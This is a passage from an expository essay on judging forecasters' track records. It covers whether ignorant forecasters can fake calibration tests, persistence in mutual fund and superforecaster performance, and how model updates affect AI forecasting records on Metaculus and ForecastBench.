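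Suppose that after 100 days the forecaster has said 75% on 40 days, of which 14 were rainy, and 25% on 60 days, of which 33 were rainy. Compared with rain on half the days in each group, the shortfall is 6 and the excess is 3, so the forecaster says 25% tomorrow with probability two-thirds. If the forecaster says 25%, the excess rises to 3.5 if it rains and falls to 2.5 if it stays dry. If the forecaster says 75%, the shortfall falls to 5.5 if it rains and rises to 6.5 if it stays dry.

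The odds of two to one balance these changes. The squares of the two totals now add up to 36 + 9 = 45, and tomorrow their sum will average 45.25, whether it rains or not. The sum grows by at most a quarter a day on average, so after 10,000 days it averages at most 2,500. Each total is then typically no more than 50 days, or half a percent of the record, and this percentage keeps shrinking.

The forecaster has to choose each forecast at random. Otherwise, an adversary who predicted the forecasts and controlled the weather could ruin the record by making it rain after every 25% forecast and keeping it dry after every 75% forecast. The method works even if the adversary knows the odds of each forecast, as long as they don't know which one the forecaster will draw.

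The forecaster never looks at the sky. If every day had an even chance of rain, these forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.3125, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Using the same method with a finer set of forecasts makes the calibration error smaller. By Murphy's formula, the forecaster would then do at least about as well as someone who always stated the base rate, but would not be guaranteed to do better.

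A tester might try to catch the forecaster with extra checks, such as calibration on Mondays or on days that follow rain. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection Is Manipulable*, proves that a forecaster can pass any list of such checks, even an infinite one. Choosing a check at random doesn't help the tester, because a forecaster who knows the odds of each choice can pass almost all of the checks. However, no computer program can produce forecasts that pass every check a computer could run.

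### The general argument

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to every test that ends after a finite number of outcomes. If a true expert would pass such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the outcomes, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever the outcomes are.

Take a test that lasts ten days. The forecaster must announce a theory, which gives a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. The argument has four steps:

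1. Treat the test as a game between the forecaster, who chooses a theory, and nature, which chooses the true probabilities of the 1,024 sequences. The forecaster wants the highest possible chance of passing, and nature wants the lowest, so the game is zero-sum.
2. Imagine that the forecaster sees nature's choice before choosing. The forecaster can announce those same probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time, because the test passes true experts.
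3. Apply the minimax theorem. In a zero-sum game where players may choose at random, going first costs a player nothing, as long as the opponent sees only the odds and not the draw. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who plays each move a third of the time breaks even on average against an opponent who knows this. There must therefore be one random way of choosing a theory that passes about 95% of the time against every choice nature could make.
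4. Nature could choose a single sequence and make it certain. The forecaster's 95% therefore holds for every sequence of wet and dry days, and not merely on average.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that this means a tester can predict the verdict before any data arrive if the forecaster may be ignorant and knows the test in advance.

The argument proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't show how to find it, a limit that Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) stress in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*. A test with 100 yes-or-no questions has about 10³⁰ possible sequences of answers, so nobody could solve the game by listing them. Calibration is an exception because its winning strategy is easy to carry out.

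### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

One way for the tester to get around the theorem is to drop its assumption that the data could come from any process. Suppose everyone agrees that the data are tosses of a single coin with an unknown bias. The tester can then require the forecaster to give the same probability every day, and require that probability to match the long-run frequency of heads. An expert who knows the bias passes, while an ignorant forecaster has to guess it and may be wrong.

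This works because the tester allows only fixed probabilities. Someone who thinks the bias could be anything would start at 50% and adjust after each toss, which the tester forbids. Pomatto (2019) shows in *Testable Forecasts* that, in general, a tester can catch ignorant forecasters if and only if some blend of the permitted theories makes predictions very far from those of every permitted theory. Processes in which tomorrow depends only on today meet this condition.

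Sandroni and Shmaya studied what happens if the tester also permits blends of coins. The theorem then applies again for any finite number of tosses. For an infinite number, they construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing.

Any such restriction requires knowing something about how the data arise. We may know enough about coins and some physical systems to justify one, but there is no agreed list of the processes that could produce wars or elections. If the list is wrong, the tester will reject an expert merely for believing something that is not on it.

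Another option is to allow tests that may never finish. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that such a test can pass true experts without being open to manipulation. Pomatto's slides explain the idea with a forecaster who announces a theory about the colours of an endless series of swans. For each theory, the tester finds a number n so large that, under the theory, there is less than a 1% chance of seeing n white swans in a row and then eventually a black one. The forecaster fails only if that happens, so a true expert fails less than 1% of the time.

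An ignorant forecaster can still choose a theory at random. But for any way of choosing, some number will almost certainly exceed the n that results. If that many white swans appear and then a black one, the forecaster will almost certainly fail, so no random strategy is safe against every sequence.

The drawback is that an expert may never pass. Even if every swan so far has been white, the next one could be black, so the test stays undecided. Olszewski and Sandroni built a test of this kind that needs weaker mathematical assumptions than Dekel and Feinberg's, but they don't claim it is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster, and they don't recommend it.

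### Contracts that ignorant forecasters refuse

A tester can also let forecasters decide whether to take the test. Suppose a client pays $1,000 for a theory and charges a $10,000 penalty if it fails a test that experts pass 99% of the time. An expert expects to gain $900. An ignorant forecaster who can fake the test expects about the same, so the client can't use the contract to tell them apart. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if no strategy for faking the test is safe, an ignorant forecaster who judges every gamble by its worst case will refuse the contract, though a more optimistic one may still accept.

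*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) proves that if expertise consists only of what a person already believes, no contract can attract every expert while deterring even some charlatans. It then assumes instead that experts know how to find things out. The client pays the forecaster a fee, and the forecaster names the outcome they consider least likely and pays a penalty if it happens.

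In their example, a trial has a 75% chance of success under one theory and a 25% chance under another. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times in four. Suppose the fee is $350, the penalty is $800 and the pilot costs $20. A charlatan who thinks the theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty and expects to lose $50. An expert who initially believes the same can cut that chance to 37.5% by running the pilot, and expects to gain $30.

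This contract deters only charlatans who realise how little they know. A charlatan who is wrongly convinced that the chance of success is 75% expects to gain $150 and will accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can both attract experts and deter every charlatan, whatever the charlatan believes.

### Comparing forecasters with one another

The theorems about a single forecaster concern whether that forecaster is right, but someone choosing between two forecasters only needs to know which is better. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, propose ranking them by the probabilities they gave to what happened. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 60% and one who always says 10% are both wrong. But after five wet and five dry days, the first has given the sequence about 135 times the probability that the second has, so the first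 gets more than 99% of the tester's confidence.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky also describe two earlier results. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein found that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, either a test based on this ratio identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts are also close to the truth. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed cross-calibration, which checks how often the event happens for each combination of forecasts. If one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the other 30% on enough days, at least one must fail, because it can't rain on both 70% and 30% of those days. A forecaster who states the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do.

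Feinberg and Stewart proved that with an expert present, an ignorant forecaster can pass only for a set of processes that is small in a technical sense. Sandroni and Shmaya note that a tester cannot learn from such results how likely the forecaster is to fail. The main drawback of comparing forecasters is that at least one must be a real expert. If both are ignorant, the ranking shows only which one did less badly.

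### Calibeating

Calibration doesn't show expertise if a forecaster who knows nothing can always achieve it. Users can also calibrate forecasts themselves, by correcting them using past frequencies. Foster and Hart call their method for doing this "calibeating" because, in the long run, it beats the forecaster's Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration error.

In their example, a forecaster says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones, in a place where it rains every other day. On days 1 and 2 a user has no record to go on and repeats the forecasts. On day 3 the forecaster says 75% again, and since it rained the last time the forecaster said 75%, the user says 100%. On day 4, by the same reasoning, the user says 0%. The user's forecasts are exactly right from day 3 on. After 100 days the forecaster's score is 0.0625 and the user's is 0.00125 (lower is better).

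The guarantee holds even if the weather pattern changes halfway through or turns out to be the worst possible one for the user's forecasts. A user can also calibeat several forecasters at once. The corrected forecasts may themselves be badly calibrated, but a second procedure, which chooses forecasts partly at random, fixes this too. An expert who used Foster and Vohra's method to become calibrated would have to discard everything they knew about the weather, whereas calibeating keeps the way the expert sorted the days.

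### Faking a lead over a baseline

Sandroni's theorem does not directly apply to most of the AI tests in the live record, because they use a baseline or compare forecasters with each other. The theorem covers tests that pass every expert who knows the true probabilities. A test that requires forecasters to beat the market fails such an expert when the true probabilities equal the market's. This suits a buyer, who can get the market's forecast for free.

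If the market's probabilities are correct, then by Ville's theorem a forecaster has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever giving the actual outcomes 20 times the probability the market gave them. Choosing forecasts at random doesn't raise that limit. So a forecaster without knowledge has no strategy that is sure to reach 20 times the market's probability, which is a lead of about 3 in total log score.

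Pomatto proves a more general version of this. A test against a fixed baseline can pass nearly all experts whose probabilities are far enough from the baseline's, and nobody can fake it. "Far" means that the expert and the baseline give very different probabilities to some event over the whole series. For instance, if an expert correctly gives each of 750 independent events a 60% chance and the market probability is 50%, the expert's forecasts imply a 99.7% chance that at least 413 of them happen, while the market's imply 0.3%. With only ten questions, no event separates the two nearly as well.

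The size of a forecaster's lead over the baseline matters. In a test Pomatto describes, a forecaster passes by giving the actual outcomes a higher probability than the baseline did. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence of answers at random, give it zero probability, and spread its probability evenly over the others. With ten yes-or-no questions and a baseline that gives every sequence the same probability, this forecaster passes in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, but the probability it gives the actual sequence is only about 0.1% higher than the baseline's. If a tournament reports only who beat the market, readers can't see how small the lead was.

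The baseline also has to be calibrated, because otherwise a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can calibeat it. If events that a market prices at 10% happen only 7% of the time, anybody who notices can say 7% instead and improve on the market's Brier score by about 0.0009 per question. This small improvement shows no ability to tell one event from another. Testers can remove it by correcting the market's prices in the same way before they score anyone.

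A calibration chart alone is weak evidence of an AI forecaster's skill, if only because a forecaster can get a perfect chart by always stating the base rate. Foster and Vohra's procedure would be awkward to use in a tournament like ForecastBench, because the forecaster needs to see some outcomes before making the next forecasts, and hundreds of forecasts are due on the same day.

### Steering by a calibrated expert

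Calibration does not protect a client from an adviser who knows the true probabilities and has an interest in the client's decision. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) models a client who takes forecasts at face value as long as the adviser passes a calibration test and ignores them otherwise. The adviser can group cases with high and low probabilities and announce the average probability for all of them, which keeps the forecasts calibrated but makes them less informative.

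Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an asset rises that day. An analyst knows each morning whether the chance of a rise is 80% or 20%, and the two are equally common. The client buys whenever the analyst's forecast is at least 60%, and the analyst earns a commission on every purchase.

An honest analyst gives an 80% chance of a rise on half the mornings, and the client buys on those mornings. A steering analyst says 60% on all of those mornings and on a random half of the others, when the chance of a rise is 20%. Two-thirds of the 60% forecasts then fall on mornings with an 80% chance and one-third on mornings with a 20% chance, which averages 60%.

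| | Honest analyst | Steering analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 80% on half the days, 20% on half | 60% on three-quarters of days, 20% on a quarter |
| Days on which the client buys | 50% | 75% |
| Client's average gain per day | 10 cents | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Both analysts are perfectly calibrated, but the steering analyst earns 50% more in commissions, and the client would do just as well by never buying. If the client were reluctant to buy at break-even, the steering analyst could mix in slightly fewer bad mornings and forecast 61%.

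A forecaster may want attention rather than a commission. Jain and Perchet imagine a financial platform whose users spend more time on it when its forecasts are vague, although precise forecasts help its reputation. The true chance that the market is in a good state is always 5% or 95%. Under suitable assumptions about the platform's interests, the calibrated policy that serves it best is to say 15% or 85%. When it knows the chance is 5%, it says 85% one time in nine.

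Calibration does limit an adviser, who can make forecasts less precise than their knowledge allows but not more precise. The analyst who knew only 80% and 20% would fail the test by saying 100% and 0%. Jain and Perchet prove that for processes whose behaviour is stable over time, an informed adviser can gain no more than they could by publicly committing to a rule for what to reveal. This assumes the penalty for failing the test is large enough that the adviser would rather pass. If the client drops the test and favours whichever actions have worked best in the past, the adviser can gain at least as much, and sometimes more.

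An ignorant adviser can also be calibrated but has less power to steer the client. Jain and Perchet show that if the process is stable and tomorrow depends only on the last few days, an ignorant adviser can guarantee roughly what they would earn by always announcing the average. In the contract example, the average is 50%, and the client never buys at that forecast.

The Brier score favours the honest analyst, but the client may not be able to tell. The steering analyst's 0.22 is better than the 0.25 from always stating the base rate, so it looks like modest skill, and the client can't know that 0.16 was possible. The client could find out by comparing the analyst with a second forecaster who also knew the true probabilities. On the mornings when the second forecaster said 20% and the analyst said 60%, the asset would rise only a fifth of the time.

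## Do fund managers and human forecasters with good records stay good?

People consult a track record because they expect past success to continue. Researchers have tested this expectation most thoroughly on mutual funds, which pool many people's savings and invest them, often in shares. Funds that beat their rivals rarely keep doing so for long. But the best human forecasters in a large tournament stayed accurate for the two years after they were selected.

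### Last year's best funds

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, followed 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993. Each January he sorted the funds into ten equal groups by their return over the previous year, then recorded each group's return over the next year. The top group beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points a year, so past returns predicted future ones.

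Skill at picking shares explained very little of this gap. About 4.6 points came from the kinds of shares the funds held. Last year's best funds happened to own many shares that had risen a lot that year, and such shares tend to do well the next year, an effect called momentum. Differences in fees accounted for another 0.7 points and trading costs for 1 point. Most of the rest came from the unusually bad results of the bottom group. The gap between the top group and the second-worst was 5.4 points, and Carhart could explain all but 0.1 points of it.

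Carhart also ranked funds by alpha, the return a fund earns beyond that of a passive portfolio with the same mix of share types. Funds in the top tenth on three years of alpha had a 17% chance of being there again in a later period, against 10% if rankings were random. Over the next five years, the group's average alpha was close to zero. Even the gap in simple returns may no longer exist. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* (Choi and Zhao, 2021) reproduced it for Carhart's years but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018.

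The year-end 2025 edition of *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, a yearly report by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues at the index company S&P, tracks 334 funds investing in large companies that were in the top half of the rankings in 2021. Only 4.5% of them stayed there in each of the next four years. If every year were a coin toss, 6.25% would have. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that outperformance tends to be luck. But the shortfall is only six funds (15 instead of 21), which could itself be chance.

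The yearly figures don't look like coin tosses either. After 2022, 196 of the 334 funds were still in the top half. A year later only 23 were, when coin tosses would have left about 98 of the 196. Many of these funds had probably made the same bet on one kind of share, which paid off in 2022 and failed in 2023. The same thing seems to have happened over longer periods. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for the next three years, compared with 6% of those that had been in the top quarter. Several hundred funds may therefore give only about as much evidence as a handful of independent bets.

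Results also vary by period and market. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, against 25% expected by chance. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard*, 16% of the European share funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there through 2025, against 6% expected by chance.

### Funds that disappear

About a third of Carhart's funds had closed by the end of 1993. Anyone who studied only the funds still open would have overestimated how well funds do, an error called survivorship bias. Suppose 800 funds have no skill and each has an even chance of beating the market each year. After three years, about 100 will have trailed the market every year. If those 100 close and drop out of the database, the other 700 will have beaten the market in about 57% of their years on average, so they will look skilled.

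Survivorship bias can also make good records seem to last longer than they do. Carhart thinks this helps explain why an earlier study found slightly more persistence over five-year periods, because it included only funds that survived the second period. He and S&P both include closed funds. According to Ganti and colleagues, 23% of American share funds in the bottom quarter closed or merged within the next five years, compared with 10% in the top quarter.

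Some funds disappear before the public sees them. Management companies often start funds with their own money and open only the successful ones to investors. The databases investors use then include those funds' good early years. AI developers do much the same when they publish only their best version's record.

S&P expects half of the funds in the top half over one five-year period to be in the top half over the next, and says stock funds fall well short of that. Only 40% of large-company funds stayed in the top half, but another 25% had closed, merged or changed their investment style. Of the remaining 75%, 53% stayed in the top half, about what chance would produce.

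### Sixteen years to see a good manager

A manager's information ratio is their average yearly lead over a benchmark divided by how much that lead typically varies from year to year. A manager who beats the benchmark by 2 percentage points a year on average, with a typical variation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5.

As Cochrane explains in his notes on mutual fund research, the luck in an average return shrinks with the square root of the number of years. After T years, the standard error of this manager's average lead is 4/√T points. The number of standard errors between the average lead and zero, called t, is therefore

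t = 2 ÷ (4/√T) = 0.5 × √T,

or, for any manager, the information ratio times the square root of the number of years. A ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to reach t = 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance. Even then, luck leaves about half of such managers below the threshold. For an 80% chance of passing, t has to be 2.8, which takes 31 years. A manager with a ratio of 0.25 needs 64 years just to reach t = 2.

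Looking at monthly or daily returns hardly helps to tell skill from luck, because dividing the decade more finely doesn't change the average lead over ten years. But a manager who spread the same money over four times as many equally good, unrelated bets would halve the variation in the lead, double the ratio of lead to variation, and need a quarter of the time to show skill.

### Looking for skill in the whole population

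Few funds last long enough for such a test, so researchers have tried to estimate how many skilled managers there are without identifying them. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) studied 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006, using a method related to Benjamini and Hochberg's false discovery rate. Funds whose true alpha is zero have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the p-values of clearly good or bad funds are nearly all low. Researchers can therefore estimate the share of zero-alpha funds from the share of funds with high p-values. If 30% of all funds have p-values above 0.6, where 40% of zero-alpha funds should be, then about 75% of funds (0.30/0.40) have zero alpha.

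Barras and colleagues estimated that 75.4% of funds had just enough skill to cover their costs, 24.0% had less and 0.6% had more. The share with more had been 14.4% at the start of 1990 and was now statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a lenient test, 170 funds, or 8.2%, seemed to beat the market after costs, but luck alone would have produced about 7.6%. Records were still of some use. When Barras and colleagues picked funds each year from the extreme top of the rankings, adjusting the cut-off to exclude lucky ones, the chosen funds earned an alpha of 1.45% a year.

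Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, simulated a world in which no fund had any alpha. For 3,156 funds from 1984 to 2006, they subtracted each fund's measured alpha from its monthly returns. They then drew 273 months at random and recalculated the t-statistic of each fund's alpha. They used the same months for every fund so that funds with similar holdings would share the same luck. They repeated this process 10,000 times.

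If many managers were skilled, the best real funds would have higher t values than the best simulated ones, but after fees they mostly did not. The fund that ranked above 95% of the others had a t of 1.54 in reality and 1.68 in the average simulation, and real funds matched simulated ones only around the top 2%. Weak funds did far worse than bad luck could explain. Before fees, the fund at the 95% rank had a t of 2.04, so some managers had skill. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before fees typically vary by about 1.25 points a year, so fewer than one manager in six beats the benchmark by more than that. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, they expect even the top 3% of active funds to do only about as well as low-cost index funds.

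Both methods may miss real skill. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, found in simulations that the method used by Barras and colleagues classified 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% as zero-alpha. This is unsurprising if a 2% lead can take 16 years to detect. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that Fama and French's simulations can also fail to detect funds with large true alphas. The share of skilled managers is therefore uncertain, but these findings do not help an investor pick a skilled one from a ten-year record.

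### Skill that investors compete away

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argue that returns can fail to persist even when managers differ in ability. Suppose a manager's choices beat the market by 4 points a year before costs. With $100 million to invest, fees and trading cost 1.5 points, and investors gain 2.5. Other investors notice and add their money, and the manager has to trade in amounts large enough to move prices against the fund. When the fund reaches $1 billion, say, fees and trading cost 4 points, and investors gain nothing over the market. The manager is as good as before and, with a 1% fee, earns $10 million a year instead of $1 million.

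Investors were right to move money into funds with good records, but doing so removed the advantage those records showed. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015) therefore measures skill by the money a fund extracts from the market rather than by its percentage return. By this measure, the average fund made about $3.2 million a year, and large differences between funds lasted up to ten years.

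Consistent with this account, Barras and colleagues found that 18% of the funds that attracted the most new money showed skill in the five years up to the inflow, compared with 2.4% in the five years after it. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because investors also put money into funds that have merely been lucky.

Fama and French reject most of the theory's predictions about returns. If money flowed in and out until every fund's advantage was used up, investors would match the market after costs, but active funds as a whole trailed it by 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year. They also note that active investors as a group cannot beat the market before costs, since one investor's gain is another's loss. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the original model also mishandles changes in a fund's size that come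 from its own investment returns. Competition for good managers may still partly explain why their returns fade, but it can't explain why so many investors stay in funds that trail the market.

### Superforecasters

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers started the Good Judgment Project in 2011 as one of five academic teams in a tournament funded by IARPA, an American agency that sponsors research for the intelligence services. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), the tournament ran until 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone.

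After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. These teams significantly outperformed all the project's other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

Anyone picked for an unusually good record should expect to do less well next time, because part of the record was luck. This effect, called regression to the mean, is smaller when more of the spread in scores comes from skill. Suppose forecasters' true Brier scores typically differ from the average by 0.01, and luck over 100 questions typically moves a score by another 0.01. Half of the variance in scores then comes from skill, so a forecaster who beat the average by 0.02 should expect to beat it by 0.01 the next year. Over 400 questions, luck typically moves a score by only 0.005, so skill accounts for four-fifths of the variance and a forecaster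 with the same 0.02 lead should expect to keep 0.016 of it.

The superforecasters' accuracy, by contrast, stayed high for two years running, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics (Mellers et al., 2015, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*). This is strong evidence that selection found real ability, since a group chosen mainly for its luck would have dropped back towards the average.

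The superforecasters' steady average doesn't prove that they were as good as their first scores suggested, because the project changed their circumstances when it selected them. They now worked in teams with other excellent forecasters, where they were more likely to share news and question one another. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Better working conditions may have hidden some regression to the mean, so part of the elite teams' advantage over ordinary forecasters may come from teamwork. A steady group average could also hide individuals who got worse while others improved.

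Superforecasters' skill seems to have outlasted the tournament. In 2024, nine years after it ended, they beat market prices on ForecastBench, though only 57 of their market questions have resolved.

### When a past record predicts a future one

Applied to funds, the calculation used for the superforecasters shows that one good year is much weaker evidence of skill. If luck typically moves a fund's return relative to the market by 4 points a year, and managers' true alphas vary by the 1.25 points that Fama and French estimate, skill accounts for about 9% of the variance in one year's results. A manager who beat the market by 8 points should then expect to beat it by about 0.7 points next year before fees, which is less than the 1.14% that the average fund in Carhart's sample charged. Over 16 years, skill accounts for about 61% of the variance in average results. A forecaster who answers hundreds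 of unrelated questions a year can reach that level much sooner.

Fast feedback also helps people improve. A forecaster who misjudges an election finds out within months and can work out why. A fund manager learns quickly whether a share rose, but it takes decades of evidence to tell whether they are good at choosing shares, and by then they may have left. Barras and colleagues mention that many managers with good records moved to hedge funds, so a fund's record may belong to someone who no longer runs it.

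Records are also more reliable if they cover varied conditions. The large-company funds' good year in 2022 was a poor guide to 2023, because one kind of market had suited them all. An AI system that tends to predict no change could build an excellent record on hundreds of questions over a quiet year, then fail in a turbulent one. Favourable conditions are a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' records, because their questions covered a range of topics, though all came from the same few years.

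A rival's good forecasts can't worsen a forecaster's Brier score, but they can shrink the forecaster's edge over the market price, because the price reflects the best forecasts once traders copy them. A hedge fund that buys an AI forecaster with a proven edge should therefore expect that edge to shrink as other funds buy the same system. But a health department that uses the system to plan for the next flu season is no worse off if every other department has the same forecast.

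## Does a record still count after the AI model is updated?

An AI forecaster's accuracy depends on its language model, its scaffold and the sources it searches, and its score also depends on which questions it answered. If any of these changes, the old record becomes a weaker guide to future accuracy. A developer can replace nearly everything behind an AI forecaster and keep its name, whereas the superforecasters who stayed accurate for two years were the same people throughout.

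Such changes can happen within a single tournament. Metaculus let outside developers update their bots during its spring 2026 season, which ran from 7 January to 15 April. Nine of the ten best-placed developers who answered its survey said their final forecasts used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Unless these nine had early access, their bots ran on other models for the first eight weeks of the fourteen-week season, so each bot's score covers at least two systems.

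### Where the skill comes from

Metaculus also runs template bots, which share one simple prompt and differ mostly in their language model, so their results show how much of a bot's success comes from its model. The best template bot won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, then came second of 96 in the next quarter, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In mid-2025, Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. After surveying developers that autumn, it concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses the best models. A developer who keeps the model but rewrites the scaffold may therefore need a new record too.

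Even a change of settings can affect how well a model forecasts. In spring 2026, the GPT-5.1 template bot scored 11.3 when the model reasoned at length and 4.6 at the standard setting (0 is the average for template bots, and higher is better). Metaculus ran eight such pairs, and the version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight. But a year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had done worse with more reasoning.

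Search providers seem to matter less. Eleven template bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research methods, and the top two scored 3.5 and 3.2, each uncertain by several points. But the second-place bot's provider did clearly better than three of the others, so changing providers can sometimes hurt performance.

### A new leader every seven weeks

Developers have good reason to keep changing models. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of general ability. GPT-4 led it for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, had taken the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, so some of these changes may be noise.

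A typical leading model keeps its lead for about seven weeks, which is rarely long enough to test a forecaster. At 1,400 questions a year, a system would answer about 190 in that time, enough to detect its skill only if it correctly forecast about 69% when the market price was 50%. A system that correctly forecast 60% would need 750 questions, which would take more than six months, or about four changes of leader. ForecastBench also has a 50-day wait, so a typical leading model would lose its lead at about the time its score appeared.

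An old model doesn't get worse when a better one appears, so its record remains useful to anyone who keeps using it, though they miss out on improvements. Bastani and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, or 0.002 every seven weeks. A gain of 0.002 is slightly smaller than the edge of a system that correctly forecasts 55% when the market price implies 50%, and that edge takes about 3,100 questions to show. The typical new leading model may well be a better forecaster than the last, but the next one will probably arrive before anyone can confirm the improvement.

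### Do successors keep their predecessors' accuracy?

A model that is better overall isn't always a better forecaster. GPT-5.2 scored 153.8 on Epoch AI's index, against 149.8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. But with the same prompt and a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 on forecasting and GPT-5.1 scored 11.3. At the standard setting, GPT-5.2 scored higher, 6.5 to 4.6. The confidence intervals overlapped in both comparisons, so the update may have made no difference to forecasting, or a difference of several points either way.

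The same tournament gives some evidence that an unchanged model's record can last. Metaculus found o3 to be clearly the best model in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 it still came fourth of the 65 template bots, just behind GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 scored nearly seven points higher on Epoch AI's index.

The largest change was between two models with the same name, the versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in June and October 2024. Metaculus ran both in otherwise identical bots in the last quarter of that year. The June version scored −9.9 relative to the other bots, and the October version scored 3.6. A single record for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" would have averaged one of the weaker forecasters with one of the better ones.

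Even a bot that Metaculus used as a fixed reference changed. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* described its GPT-4o template bot as a "good, stable control" and took its falling rank as evidence that other bots were improving. The bot came 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. But Metaculus later reported that over that year OpenAI had slightly altered GPT-4o, Metaculus had changed the news source and part of the prompt, and the bot had started answering new types of question. The other bots probably did improve, but the rankings can't show how much of the fall was due to that.

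### Scores that move when the forecasts don't

A forecaster's published score can also change when its forecasts and their outcomes stay the same. This happened to the superforecasters on ForecastBench when its market questions got harder. The Institute's conversion amounts to

index = 100 × (1 − √(C − edge)),

where C is the market price's average squared error across all the market questions. With the superforecasters' unchanged edge of 0.0173, the rise in C from about 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August lowered their index from 80.3 to 75.6.

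The score of a forecaster who exactly matched the market would also have fallen, from 76.3 to 72.3. The superforecasters' lead over that forecaster therefore shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3, even though their edge over the market had not changed. Dominus recommends quoting the edge itself, which doesn't depend on C.

Changing the scale can also alter a projection. When the Forecasting Research Institute switched from the Brier score to the index, its projected date for AI systems to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027. Kučinskas and colleagues explain that improvement that forms a straight line on one scale forms a curve on the other. After a reader's objection, the Institute acknowledged that the index lacks the Brier score's strict propriety, which ensures that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. For a single question, the index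 depends on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, so forecasters can improve their expected score by overstating their certainty.

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by keeping every forecast, its outcome and the market price at the time. They can then recalculate old and new scores with the same formula.

### Freezing a version

The simplest way to keep a record relevant is to continue using the version of the model that produced it. Customers can't always do this when the model runs on its developer's computers, as the changes to GPT-4o show. They have more control over open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves, but these tend to be weaker. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, scored 152.7 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, and well below the leader at the time, GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored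 161.3.

A frozen model's training knowledge also grows out of date, although the model can search for recent news. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes models from its estimates of question difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Freezing makes most sense for a user who values known accuracy more than the chance of a small improvement.

### Running old and new side by side

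A developer can instead have both versions answer the same open questions at the same time. Suppose they answer 200 questions and their forecasts typically differ by five percentage points. By MacKay's bound, the standard error of the difference between their average Brier scores is at most 0.0035. If the two versions score the same, the developer can be fairly confident that the new one isn't worse by more than about 0.007. Ruling out a serious decline takes far fewer questions than proving a small improvement, which would take thousands.

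Comparing two versions takes far fewer questions when both answer the same ones. Suppose instead that each version answered a different set of 200 questions, and that squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. The standard error of the difference between their average scores would be 0.015, and matching the precision of the side-by-side test would take about 18 times as many questions.

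Developers should also keep one old version running for several updates, because errors accumulate if they compare each new version only with the one before. After seven updates, the uncertainty about the total change is about 2.6 times as large as it is for one comparison. ForecastBench has a similar problem when forecasters share no questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had none in common, so the benchmark compared them through other models. Bastani and colleagues warn that such rankings are less certain.

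### Starting from a discounted record

A successor's first hundred outcomes say little on their own, and its predecessor's record is still some evidence about it. Statisticians combine the two with a shrinkage estimate, which pulls a noisy new result towards what earlier evidence suggests:

estimated edge = (1 − w) × old edge + w × new edge, where w = n/(n + k).

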